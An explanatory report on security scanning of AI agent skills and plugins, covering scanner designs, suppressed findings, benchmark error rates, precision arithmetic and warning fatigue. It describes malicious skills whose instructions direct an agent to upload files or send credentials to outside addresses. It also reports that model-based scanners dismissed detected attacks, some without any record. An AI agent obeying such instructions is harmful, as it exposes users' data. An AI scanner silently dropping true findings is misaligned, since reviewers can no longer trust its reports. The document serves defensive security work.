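# Suppressed warnings and accepted exceptions in security scanning of AI agent skills and plugins

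## Skills, plugins, scanners and exceptions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks on a computer. It reads files, runs commands, calls online services and sends messages, usually through the accounts of the person who set it up. People extend agents by installing add-ons that somebody else wrote, and some of those add-ons steal data. Sites that distribute add-ons and organisations that use them therefore run scanners, programs that inspect an add-on and report possible security problems. Much of what scanners report is harmless, so reviewers record exceptions, which are decisions to stop showing a reported problem, to leave it unfixed, or to keep it from blocking an installation. An exception saves reviewers from judging the same harmless thing repeatedly, but it can hide something harmful that arrives later.

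### What people install

Without tools, a language model can only propose steps. The user has to carry them out, as Granados (2026) notes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. Add-ons supply the tools or the knowledge of how to use them.

A skill is a folder that contains a file named SKILL.md. The file begins with a name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and other files. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the open format, agents load a skill in stages. The name and description of every installed skill enter the model's context at startup, the agent loads the full instructions when a task calls for them, and scripts stay on disk until the agent needs them. An experimental field in SKILL.md lists tools the agent may use without further approval. The skill's author writes this list, not the person who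 installs the skill.

A plugin is a package of code that adds functions to the agent itself. In OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, plugins add tools, background services, commands and hooks (code that runs automatically at set moments). A plugin can also contain skills.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The application that contains the model connects to the server, and the model can then call the server's functions, such as searching a database or opening a support ticket. The server may run on the user's machine or remotely.

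Installing any of these comes close to running a stranger's code with the agent's privileges, and installing a plugin does exactly that. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), an entry in a database of security advisories, records that OpenClaw plugins run inside the agent's own process and count as trusted code. The designers of the Model Context Protocol warn that tools "represent arbitrary code execution", and Red Hat's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* gives the same warning about servers on the user's machine.

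A skill can be dangerous even if it contains only text, as many do. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* that the agent follows the instructions in SKILL.md and can run scripts or call other tools to carry them out, using its own privileges. One of their examples, which needs no malicious program, is a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes the danger to the lack of any barrier between a skill's logic and the agent's authority, which lets a malicious skill act through sessions in which the agent is already logged in.

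Skills can also have access to secrets. Many need an API key, a string of characters that identifies a customer to an online service. According to OpenClaw's *Skills* documentation, the agent puts the keys configured for its skills in the host process's environment for the length of a run, and any code in that process can read them. The documentation advises users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them.

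### Hubs and the start of scanning

A hub is a public site that lists add-ons for people, and sometimes agents, to install. Hubs differ in how much they control. ClawHub, the hub for OpenClaw, stores the skills itself, whereas skills.sh indexes skills stored in other people's code repositories (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, *Context Matters*, 2026). SkillsMP indexes more than four million skill files and runs no scanner. ClawHub has grown quickly. It listed 18,412 skills in March 2026, and Yang and colleagues later collected 85,130 from it.

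In February 2026 the security company Koi reported in *ClawHavoc* (2026) that 341 of the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub were malicious, 335 of them from a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The campaign's skills posed as wallet trackers, video tools and the like, and their instructions told users to install a "prerequisite" designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency.

Hubs began scanning skills after this and similar reports. On 7 February, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would check every skill published to ClawHub. Under that first scheme, ClawHub approved skills that VirusTotal rated benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily, in case a clean one later became malicious.

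### From file to verdict

A scanner checks the files in an add-on and reports findings. Each finding describes one problem and gives its rule or category, its location in the files and its severity. ClawHub's severity levels are Info, Low, Medium, High and Critical. (Writers on static analysis, the automatic checking of program code without running it, call a finding a warning.) The scanner then uses the findings to reach a verdict on the whole add-on, such as allow or block. Scanners differ in how they find problems and how they turn severities into a verdict.

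The simplest scanners apply fixed rules. ClawHub has such an engine, which Yang and colleagues call ClawHub-Mod because it has no public name. It searches each readable file for patterns that suggest credential theft, hidden instructions and similar behaviour. Each match becomes a finding with a severity, and the engine maps the results to clean, suspicious or malicious. A community tool, skillscan-security, also has rules for combinations, such as code that reads a secret and contacts the network, and gives each finding a confidence score. In the strict setting that Yang and colleagues used, it blocks a skill when a designated rule matches or the combined score reaches 70, counting only findings with a confidence of at least 0.75. Fixed rules take little compute and give the same answer on every run. But they match only patterns that someone foresaw, and the harmful part of a skill may be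 a sentence of plain English.

A second group of scanners adds a language model to the rules. Cisco's skill-scanner puts the skill's contents into a single prompt, and the model returns findings with severities and explanations. The tool merges these with its rule findings and keeps the higher severity where two overlap, so the model can add findings or raise the severity of existing ones but cannot remove any. A single High or Critical finding blocks the skill.

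NVIDIA's SkillSpector gives its language model more power. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* lists 68 patterns that the tool covers and describes the language-model stage as optional. With that stage on, three model-based analysers look for particular problems, such as a mismatch between what a skill declares and what it does. Another model pass then checks all findings, including those from fixed rules, against the files and discards any it does not confirm. SkillSpector adds up the severity scores of the remaining findings, multiplies the sum by a coefficient if the skill contains executable scripts, and recommends against installation if the total reaches a threshold.

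The remaining scanners hand the whole package to an agent. In Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, the agent first opens and searches the files to learn what the project is for, then compares SKILL.md with the code and writes up candidate findings with evidence, and finally reviews the candidates and drops those it considers false. The tool subtracts points from 100 for each remaining finding. Because it doesn't issue a verdict, Yang and colleagues counted a score of 60 or less as a block, which one High finding or two Medium ones can produce. Another of these scanners, skill-vetter, is itself a skill that instructs a coding agent to check the files and requested permissions, write a report and give a verdict. These scanners take about one to four and a half minutes per skill, while ClawHub-Mod takes a twentieth of a second.

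ClawHub now combines SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard with its own review. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits* page, the resulting risk level describes how much power the add-on has, while the audit status, such as Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, describes what the user should do about it. A skill that posts to the user's account may be labeled Medium risk and Review even if nothing is wrong with it, since "powerful behavior is not automatically bad". ClawHub also leaves low-confidence findings out of its public summary, before any user writes an exception.

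The effect of hiding a finding depends on how the scanner turns severity into a verdict. If one High finding is enough to block an add-on, hiding the only High finding changes the verdict to allow, while hiding one of two changes nothing. If the scanner adds up scores, hiding one finding lowers the total and can bring an add-on below the blocking threshold even though its other findings still count. Both cases assume that the scanner removes hidden findings before it computes the verdict. A scanner that only leaves them out of the printed report will still block the add-on.

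### Counting the errors

Suppose that a scanner checks 1,000 add-ons, of which 10 are malicious, with these invented results:

| | Scanner blocks | Scanner allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of add-ons that are malicious before any scan, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of malicious add-ons that the scanner blocks, here 9 of 10, or 90%. False positives are the harmless add-ons that it blocks, and the false-positive rate is their share of all harmless add-ons, here 99 of 990, or 10%. Precision is the share of blocked add-ons that are malicious, here 9 of 108, or about 8%. Although the scanner classifies 90% of both malicious and harmless add-ons correctly, 11 of every 12 add-ons it blocks are harmless.

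Precision is low because the base rate of malicious add-ons is low. With the same recall and false-positive rate but half as many malicious add-ons, precision would drop to about 4%. Measured base rates vary widely. Koi's count for ClawHub in February 2026 was 12%, whereas a study that Yang and colleagues cite confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. The two counts used different samples and methods, so another team can't simply adopt either figure as its own base rate.

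A finding can describe the code correctly and still be a false positive. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a scanner blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls on the user's behalf, because it sent its API key to an outside service. That service belonged to the company that had issued the key, and such services normally use the key to check who is making a request. Yang and colleagues also label some skills "risky" because they could cause harm even though their authors don't intend any. A finding on a risky skill still deserves a repair.

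### The forms an exception takes

An exception is the decision; a suppression is the mechanism by which the scanner carries it out. Vendors expect users to make such decisions. NVIDIA's guidance has severe findings block a release until somebody fixes them or formally accepts them. The decision can take several forms:

- A comment in the file, beside the line in question, that switches the scanner off for that line. It travels with the code. In an add-on from a hub, the person who can write it is the stranger whose code the scanner is supposed to check.
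- An entry in the scanner's configuration, which typically names a rule and a file or folder. The team that runs the scanner keeps this entry, separately from the add-on.
- A baseline, a stored list of existing findings, so that later scans report only what is new. A single command can accept hundreds of findings that nobody has read.
- An allowlist by name, which covers add-ons, tools or publishers whose findings the scanner ignores. Names are weak identifiers. In OpenClaw, for instance, a skill's name comes from its own SKILL.md, and two different folders can use the same one.
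- A changed threshold. A team that used to block on High findings and now blocks only on Critical ones has accepted every High finding, present and future, without a list of what it accepted.
- A one-time approval that the software remembers. The Model Context Protocol obliges applications to get the user's consent before the model calls a tool, though the protocol cannot enforce this. An application that stores the first "yes" and never asks again has turned it into an exception.

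Every exception has a match key, the set of properties that a finding must share with the exception before the scanner hides it. The key for a suppression comment may be one rule on one line. An allowlist matches on a name, and a changed threshold matches only on severity. A broad key saves more work because it also covers future findings.

### A weather skill

In an invented example, a team installs a skill that fetches weather forecasts. Its script reads the forecast service's API key from the environment and sends it to the service with each request. The scanner reports a High finding under its credential access rule and blocks the skill. A reviewer reads the script, sees that the key goes only to the company that issued it, and adds a configuration entry that hides findings from that rule in the weather skill's folder. The reviewer's judgement is correct, and the skill is no longer blocked.

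Six months later the skill's author, or someone who has taken over their account, publishes an update. The script still fetches forecasts, but a new line reads the key to the team's email service and sends it to an address unrelated to weather. Koi found a cruder version of this on ClawHub, where a skill named rankaj posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's credentials file to an outside collection address. The team's scanner detects the new line and produces a High finding under the credential-access rule. But the rule and the folder match the old entry, so the scanner hides the finding, reports nothing and allows the skill.

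The team now has an unintended suppression, meaning an exception that hides a later finding that nobody has reviewed. Deleting the exception would bring back the false alarm about the forecast key on every scan, which the reviewer correctly dismissed. The team needs a way to keep that alarm dismissed and still see the new finding.

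## Measure how often the scanner is wrong

A team that scans many add-ons has hundreds of findings to judge. Before it decides which ones deserve an exception, it needs to know how often the scanner is wrong, overall and for each rule. Published tests give a first estimate, but malicious skills are far more common in those tests than on any hub. The team therefore has to correct the figures with a short calculation and then check the result against a sample of its own add-ons.

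### Six scanners on the same skills

Yang and colleagues ran the six scanners described above on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from six public datasets. Some of the skills came from hubs, and researchers had built the rest as test cases. The team rechecked the hub skills' labels by hand, asking whether the author intended to compromise the user and whether the skill could cause harm. A skill is malicious if its author had malicious intent, even if it could not cause harm, and suspicious if the intent is unclear. A skill with legitimate intent is risky if it could still cause harm, and benign if not. The test left out risky and suspicious skills because the scanners don't distinguish them.

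Each scanner that uses a language model was tested with Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, which anyone can download, and with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI sells as a service. Each cell below gives recall, then the false-positive rate, in percent.

| Scanner | Rules only | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod | 7.4 / 0 | – | – | – |
| skillscan-security | 85.1 / 50.4 | – | – | – |
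| skill-scanner (Cisco) | 36.1 / 12.0 | 95.1 / 17.8 | 94.1 / 17.6 | 88.1 / 16.6 |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | 52.0 / 17.3 | 68.7 / 7.0 | 85.8 / 10.3 | 94.2 / 22.2 |
| skill-vetter | – | 93.0 / 6.3 | 92.4 / 7.1 | 94.6 / 30.8 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | – | 87.5 / 13.6 | 79.8 / 7.3 | 86.1 / 8.5 |

skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had the best balance. It missed 62 malicious skills and blocked 37 benign ones. With the same model, skill-scanner missed only 43 malicious skills but blocked 105 benign ones. ClawHub's own rules blocked no benign skill at all, and caught 66 of the 886 malicious ones.

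These figures are pooled, and the same scanner can do well on one dataset and badly on another. AI-Infra-Guard with DeepSeek-V4 caught 97% of the malicious skills in one set of test cases but under 10% of those in MalWild, a set collected from hubs. An earlier study had labelled all 34 of MalWild's benign skills malicious, so they look more suspicious than ordinary skills and are more likely to cause false positives.

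### Why scanners block harmless skills

Yang and colleagues took each benign skill that a scanner had blocked, examined up to three of the findings responsible, and sorted 2,790 findings by cause.

| Cause | Share | Example of what a scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Access to credentials or local state | 36% | A skill reading its own configuration file |
| Code that looks exploitable | 19% | An ordinary JavaScript function declaration, taken for dynamic code execution |
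| Mismatch between declared scope and behaviour | 12% | Use of the Bash shell, which the skill had declared in a form the rule didn't recognise |
| Instruction-like text | 10% | A line telling the agent to go on to phase 3 without asking |
| Installers or remote code | 9% | The official installation command of SDKMAN, a tool that installs software development kits |
| Material the scanner couldn't analyse | 6% | A skill whose code was missing |
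| Content the model judged harmful | 3% | A trading skill without risk warnings |
| Dependencies | 3% | A package without a fixed version |
| Obfuscated or hidden content | under 1% | Invisible spaces with nothing hidden in them |

The weather skill falls into the largest group. Of the findings about credentials and local state, 47% concerned ordinary use of a service, such as logging in, and 39% concerned local data. In the other 14%, the scanner had mistaken a description, a placeholder or a chance keyword for access to a secret.

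Publishers have the same problem. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of skills for research agents in which a scan reported critical findings on 11 skills. Eight of the 11 name a credential in their own header. The library's maintainers concluded that three of the scanner's rules are systematically wrong when a skill reads its own API key and calls its own service. They didn't extend that conclusion to a fourth rule with a similar name, because one of its findings was genuine and had led to a fix. Dismissing every finding labelled "exfiltration" would have discarded that one too.

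Some of these errors are misreadings, and in others the scanner reads the code correctly but draws the wrong conclusion. Among the findings on exploitable code, 45% were misreadings, such as an example in the documentation that the scanner took for a command. In 54%, the scanner had found a real shell command or database query, but only the user or the skill itself could supply its input. The remaining 1% pointed to possible vulnerabilities. In their study of malicious skills, Liu, Chen and colleagues found misreadings in Cisco's scanner as well. It raised a code-injection alert at `re.compile()`, a harmless Python function for preparing search patterns, because its rule matched any call named "compile".

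Most of the highest-severity findings seem to be correct detections of patterns in harmless code. ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark* examined the five skills that each of eight scanners had scored as most severe. None of the 40 entries was malicious. In 31, the scanner had correctly detected a pattern that had a legitimate purpose, and in 9 it had misread the skill. Many of the listed skills were security tools, and a program that looks for attacks has to contain descriptions of them. The benchmark is small, used no language models in the scanners, and relied on an AI agent to judge the skills, but a much larger scan had a similar result. In *SkillsMetric* (2026), a rule-based scorer flagged 1.75% of 138,133 skills, and manual review found that the top-scoring ones were mostly legitimate tools such as antivirus scanners.

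The mix of causes differs by scanner. Credentials and local state account for about half of the examined findings from skillscan-security but only 18% of those from AI-Infra-Guard. SkillSpector produced two thirds of all the scope mismatch findings because it uses a separate model call to compare what a skill declares with what it does. A team can't tell from the pooled table which rules cause its own noise.

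### How a language model moves the error

The language model in Cisco's skill-scanner can add findings but can't remove them, so it raised the false-positive rate from 12.0% with rules alone to about 17% or 18%. It also raised recall from 36.1% to at least 88.1%, because a model can recognise an attack written in plain English.

SkillSpector's model also reviews findings and discards some, so it can raise or lower the false-positive rate. Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 discarded more false findings than they added, and the rate fell from 17.3% to 7.0% and 10.3%, respectively. GPT-5.4 added more than it discarded, and the rate rose to 22.2%.

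The same review also dismisses true findings. SkillSpector let through 109 malicious skills that its rules alone would have blocked, counting a skill once for each model. AI-Infra-Guard detected the attack and then dismissed it in 324 of its 412 misses. skill-vetter did the same in 151 of 177, usually because the skill contained no executable code, even though its written instructions directed the attack. In 29 of AI-Infra-Guard's misses, the finding disappeared from the final report without explanation. Someone who reads only that report can't tell such a skill from one on which the scanner found nothing, so the model's dismissal is in effect an unrecorded exception.

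The choice of model matters most for skill-vetter. Moving from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4 raised its recall by less than two percentage points, but raised its false-positive rate from 6.3% to 30.8% and its cost per skill from about a tenth of a cent to about 50 cents. Yang and colleagues then added two passages to skill-vetter's instructions. Under the first, the agent must not dismiss an attack merely because the skill contains no code or the harm comes later. The second lists things that don't by themselves justify rejection, such as a skill authenticating with its own service. On 150 new benign skills from MalSkillBench, one of the six datasets, GPT-5.4's false positives fell from an average of 66 to 9, and its misses fell too. But with Qwen3.6, on a benchmark not used in the analysis, misses rose from 109 to 114 of 154 malicious skills.

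Model-based scanners can also give different verdicts on the same skill from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues ran each one three times with Qwen3.6 and the same settings. On MalWild, AI-Infra-Guard's verdicts differed between runs on 64% of the skills, SkillSpector's on 57%, skill-vetter's on 33% and skill-scanner's on 16%. The overall scores barely moved, because as errors disappeared on some skills, others appeared elsewhere. A finding that is missing from one scan may therefore return in a later one even if the add-on hasn't changed.

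### From error rates to precision

In the benchmark, 95.7% of the skills that skill-vetter blocked with Qwen3.6 were malicious. But 60% of all skills in the benchmark were malicious, so the figure has to be recalculated for the share of malicious skills on a given hub.

The most careful count of malicious skills comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two skill indexes, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They picked out 4,287 candidates using pattern rules and a language model that read the instructions. They then ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials, and 762 did something suspicious, such as sending those credentials to an outside address. Two reviewers independently examined these and confirmed 157 as malicious, which gives the 0.16% base rate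 mentioned earlier.

If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Of 10,000 skills at this base rate, 16 are malicious and 9,984 are harmless. skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 catches about 15 of the malicious skills (93.0%) and blocks about 630 of the harmless ones (6.3%). Its precision is therefore about 2.3%, or 15 of 645 blocked skills. skill-scanner with the same model also catches about 15 but blocks about 1,780 harmless skills, for a precision of about 0.85%. A reviewer would have to clear about 42 harmless skills for every malicious one with skill-vetter and about 117 with skill-scanner.

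skill-scanner's slightly higher recall is worth very little here. It would catch one more malicious skill than skill-vetter in every 30,000 scanned, at the price of about 3,400 more false alarms. For a team with 60 installed skills, both scanners would most likely find nothing malicious because there is nothing to find. skill-vetter would still block about four of the 60 and skill-scanner about 11.

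At such base rates, a scanner's precision depends mostly on its false-positive rate. A scanner with skill-vetter's recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.15%, or one harmless skill in 670, for half of the skills it blocks to be malicious. *MalSkills* (2026) reports results that imply a rate close to this. Its detector flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills, and reviewers confirmed 400 of them, a precision of 65%. But the reviewers had built the detector themselves, and nobody knows how many malicious skills it missed. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested detectors on skills from sources they hadn't seen before. Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector, both run without a language model, blocked about 1% or less of the harmless skills but caught only 2.5% and none of the malicious ones, respectively. A simple text classifier caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but also blocked 62.4% of the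 harmless ones.

A few hundred benign skills are too few to show whether a scanner is precise enough for a hub, even if it blocks none of them. ClawHub's own rules blocked none of 591 benign skills, but a scanner with an actual false-positive rate of 0.5% would still produce that result about one time in 20. At that rate, the rules would raise about 50 false alarms and catch one malicious skill per 10,000 skills.

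### What could make the estimate wrong

Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills and call that count a lower bound. Their first stage screened out 94,093 skills before testing. They also reviewed a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and judged that 93% of that sample contained triggers that hadn't fired during 60 seconds in a container. If all such candidates were malicious, the base rate would be about 4% and skill-vetter's precision nearly 40%.

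Other evidence suggests the opposite. When Yang and colleagues rechecked the 157 skills by intent and harm, they upheld only 95 as malicious. They judged 34 benign and 28 risky or suspicious. Liu and colleagues point out that the sites removed all 157 after receiving the reports, but a site can remove a skill without being sure that it is an attack. One actor published 85 of the 157, so a single campaign more than doubled the rate.

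Neither site in that study was ClawHub. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot from 31 May 2026 in which ClawHub's automated review rated 206 of 67,453 skills malicious. A language model produced nearly all of those ratings, and people had not checked them. The rate was much higher during the ClawHavoc campaign. Koi counted 341 malicious skills among 2,857 at the start of February, and *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives Koi's later figure of 824 by mid-February, when ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills. If the two scanners' benchmark rates stayed the same, their precision would vary as follows.

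| Count of malicious skills | Base rate | skill-vetter | skill-scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' recheck, 95 of 98,380 | 0.10% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% | 2.3% | 0.85% |
| Koc and colleagues, 206 of 67,453 | 0.31% | 4.3% | 1.6% |
| Koi, mid-February, 824 of about 10,700 | 7.7% | 55% | 31% |
| Koi, start of February, 341 of 2,857 | 12% | 67% | 42% |

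A team that measured the scanner's error rate during an attack campaign would find the same scanner wrong far more often a few months later, and a team that measured between campaigns would find it wrong far less often during the next one.

The false-positive rates are as uncertain as the base rates, because a hub's ordinary skills differ from benchmark skills. Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's published results for 84,560 skills on ClawHub. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of them, rated at least one finding High or above on 50.4%, and reported a finding of Low severity or above on 91.4%. AI-Infra-Guard had High findings on 28.0%. On the benchmark, SkillSpector with a language model had blocked between 7.0% and 22.2% of benign skills. If about 0.3% of ClawHub's skills are malicious, fewer than 1% of the skills SkillSpector advised against installing are malicious,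 even if it catches every malicious skill.

Results for the same tool vary just as widely across collections. Yang and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of about 17% for Cisco's scanner with a language model. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports 53.7% on SkillTrustBench, where Yang and colleagues' results work out at about a quarter. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), the scanner flagged 33 of 60 benign skills when the test counted its alerts, and 40 of 60 when the scanner used a small language model and the test counted its verdict. The tests used different benign skills, models and blocking rules, any of which can change the rate. The gap is widest for SkillFortify, Bhardwaj's scanner, which blocked none of the benign skills in the benchmark he built for it and 49.9% in *MaliciousSkillBench*.

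One measurement comes from ordinary skills. Liu and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner on their whole collection and found a precision of at most 1.1%, even assuming it caught all 157 malicious skills. That implies it flagged at least 14% of the collection, close to the 12.0% of benign skills that its rules blocked in the benchmark. The calculated precision of around 1% is therefore about right, at least for this tool.

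In all these figures, a finding counts as false unless the add-on is malicious, which is a severe standard. Koc and colleagues describe SkillSpector's findings as advisory signals of risk, not accusations, and by that standard a finding on a skill with needlessly broad permissions is correct. Xiong and Zhang (2026) used a milder standard in *After the Party*, counting a flag as right if the skill gave a definite reason for a person to review it. They found a precision of 67% for ClawHub's model-based scanner, 75% for its static rules and 51% for VirusTotal. A scanner may therefore be right about malice in only 1% of its blocks and still flag something worth reading more than half the time. The team should choose its standard before it counts false findings.

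### Testing the team's own scanner

A team can find out how often its scanner is wrong on its own add-ons by checking a sample of them. Published rates don't show this, and they don't cover plugins or MCP servers because they all come from skills. Xiong and Zhang's study is a good model because it is small enough to copy. They had 276 skills whose files exactly matched the scanned version, sampled 180 of them, and had two people label each one.

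The team first lists the add-ons scanned in a given period, with a hash of each file so that nobody later labels a different version from the one scanned. It also records the scanner's version, the language model, the active rules and the blocking threshold.

The team then draws two samples, one of add-ons that the scanner flagged and one of add-ons that it passed. Xiong and Zhang sampled 80 flagged add-ons and 100 passed ones. Within the flagged group, the team should sample each rule separately, because a random draw would consist mostly of the noisiest rule's findings. It must then weight each rule's result by the number of findings that rule produced. Suppose one rule produced 400 findings and another 20, and the team reads 40 of the first and all 20 of the second. If 2 of the 40 and 10 of the 20 are correct, the raw share is 12 of 60, or 20%. But the 2 correct findings in 40 represent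 about 20 in 400, so the weighted estimate is 30 of 420, or about 7%.

Two people should label each add-on without seeing the scanner's output, since a High rating makes it harder to judge the code on its merits. Yang and colleagues' four labels (malicious, suspicious, risky and benign) work well if the team writes down beforehand what each one requires. The two then settle their disagreements, or a third person decides, as in the *MalSkills* study. The team should keep the original labels, because frequent disagreement means the definitions are too vague. The two reviewers in Liu and colleagues' study agreed on 94.5% of cases.

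The reviewers open the findings only after that. For each one, they record whether the scanner misread the file, described it correctly but reported harm where there was none, identified something that needs repair, or identified an attack. A finding can be wrong even when the add-on is malicious, for example if it flags the documentation and misses the theft of a key. Counting by add-on would record that finding as a success for the rule.

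Precision for a rule is the number of right findings, k, divided by the number examined, n. The team should compute it twice, once counting only attacks and once counting everything that called for action. Small samples make both figures shaky, so each needs an interval. The Wilson interval behaves well when n is small and the share is close to zero. With p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

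(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If 3 of 40 findings are right, the estimated precision is 7.5%, with an interval from 2.6% to 19.9%. If none of the 40 is right, the upper end is still about 9%, so the sample is a weak basis for switching the rule off. Xiong and Zhang used larger samples and still got wide intervals, from 57% to 92% for the precision of the static rules.

Counting only attacks will usually give a team too few cases to be useful. At a precision of 2.3%, a team would have to examine about 130 blocked add-ons to have a 95% chance of finding at least one malicious one. For individual rules, a team can realistically measure only the broader count. The team can use it to find rules that waste reviewers' time, but not to prove that a rule will never catch an attack.

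At Liu and colleagues' base rate, about one in more than 9,000 skills that skill-vetter allows would be malicious, so a sample of 100 passed add-ons will almost never include one. To measure recall, the team needs known malicious add-ons, and several of the datasets that Yang and colleagues used are public. The scanner only has to read them, so they can stay on an isolated machine where no agent will load them. The sample of passed add-ons is still worth labelling because it reveals risky ones. Xiong and Zhang estimated that 24% of the skills that none of the three scanners had flagged deserved a person's review.

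The team should repeat the measurement when it changes the language model, updates the scanner or its rules, moves the blocking threshold, or starts installing a different kind of add-on. The labels stay valid as long as the files don't change, so the team can keep the labelled add-ons as a fixed test set and rerun the scanner on them. If the scanner uses a language model, it should run three times on each add-on both before and after the change. Otherwise the team may mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the change.

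## Estimate how long people will keep reading the warnings

A scanner can protect a team even if only 2% of its blocks are correct, as long as reviewers read every finding carefully, but they rarely keep that up. Warning decay is the fall in the share of warnings people act on as the warnings repeat, age or prove false. It has three causes, and each calls for a different remedy. First, people discount a source that is usually wrong. Second, they stop noticing a message they have seen many times, even if it is correct, an effect psychologists call habituation. Third, a warning that arrives long after the work it concerns may not reach anyone who feels responsible for it.

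Most of the evidence comes from static analysis and experiments with alarms. The figures for AI agents are about permission prompts, where an agent asks its user before running a command, so they apply to scanner findings only by analogy.

### Warnings that are usually false

Like add-on scanners, even very sensitive danger detectors often have low precision, according to *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995). For *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% answered all or none. If true and false alarms look alike, someone who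 answers a quarter of them catches only a quarter of the true ones.

*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes the experience of Coverity, which sells a bug-finding tool and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. When more than 30% of findings are false, people can easily start to ignore the tool. They then label true but complicated findings false, and trust falls further. Coverity aims for less than 20%. Early findings matter most, because people tend to dismiss the tool if the first three or so are false. These are a vendor's rules of thumb from sales and support work, not experimental results.

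Google's limit is stricter. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) defines an effective false positive as a finding after which the developer takes no positive action, even if the finding is correct. Checks that comment during code review may produce up to 10% effective false positives, and checks that stop the build may produce none. If readers' clicks on "Not useful" exceed 10% of their clicks on "Please fix" for an analyser, the team disables it until its authors improve it. In January 2018 readers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times. The ratio leaves out people who click neither button, so an analyser that everyone ignores could stay under the limit. The 10% figure was a somewhat arbitrary choice that turned out to suit developers.

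Developers sometimes distrust a correct warning because of its wording. One Google check warned that a formatting function had received too many arguments. About once a week a developer reported the check as wrong, but it was right every time, because the function accepted only one kind of placeholder and the developer had used another. The team added this explanation to the message, and the reports stopped.

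A low fix rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Kim and Ernst (2007), in *Which Warnings Should I Fix First?*, ran three bug-finding tools on a mid-history version of each of three Java projects. Over the next one to four years, bug fixes changed the lines flagged by only 6%, 9% and 9% of the warnings. But the developers of two of the projects confirmed that they used no such tools, so they had not seen the warnings.

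These figures measure how often a warning pointed to something worth fixing. Developers later changed 4%, 7% and 12% of all lines in bug fixes, so the warnings were hardly a better guide than lines picked at random. The tools' own priority ratings didn't help. Kim and Ernst got better results by ranking categories of warnings by how often developers had removed them in the past, especially in bug fixes. Among the top 30 warnings, the share that pointed to a later fix rose from 3%, 12% and 8% to 9%, 23% and 21%.

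To reduce distrust, a team can raise the share of useful findings that people see, one rule at a time, by switching off or correcting the rules with the worst records and ranking the others by how often reviewers acted on them. It should also keep results stable. Coverity tries to change fewer than 5% of findings with each release, because users expect the same result from run to run. In the tests on MalWild, some model-based scanners' results varied far more than that between identical runs.

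### Warnings that repeat

Habituation starts early. In brain scans reported in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues), activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed 15 people over a working week, showing them images of warnings in a scanner each day. Their eyes paused about 9.1 times per image on the first day and about 7.4 times on the fifth, though their attention partly recovered overnight.

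To find out whether people also stop obeying warnings, Vance and colleagues ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students. Each weekday the students chose, installed and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had been told to refuse any app that requested one of four forbidden permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording from the microphone at any time, and they had passed a quiz on these. They saw about five permission lists a day, and about a third of the lists contained a forbidden permission.

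At the start, the students refused 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design refused 55%, while those who saw its colours, symbols and animations change refused 76%. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of refusing halve about every 26 warnings with a constant design and about every 58 with a changing one. A break of a day or more roughly doubles the odds of refusing at the next warning.

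Habituation must account for at least part of this decline, because changing the warnings' design slowed it even though a new colour doesn't make a warning more reliable. The students may also have learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning. Distrust can't explain much of the decline, because the lists showed them exactly what to look for.

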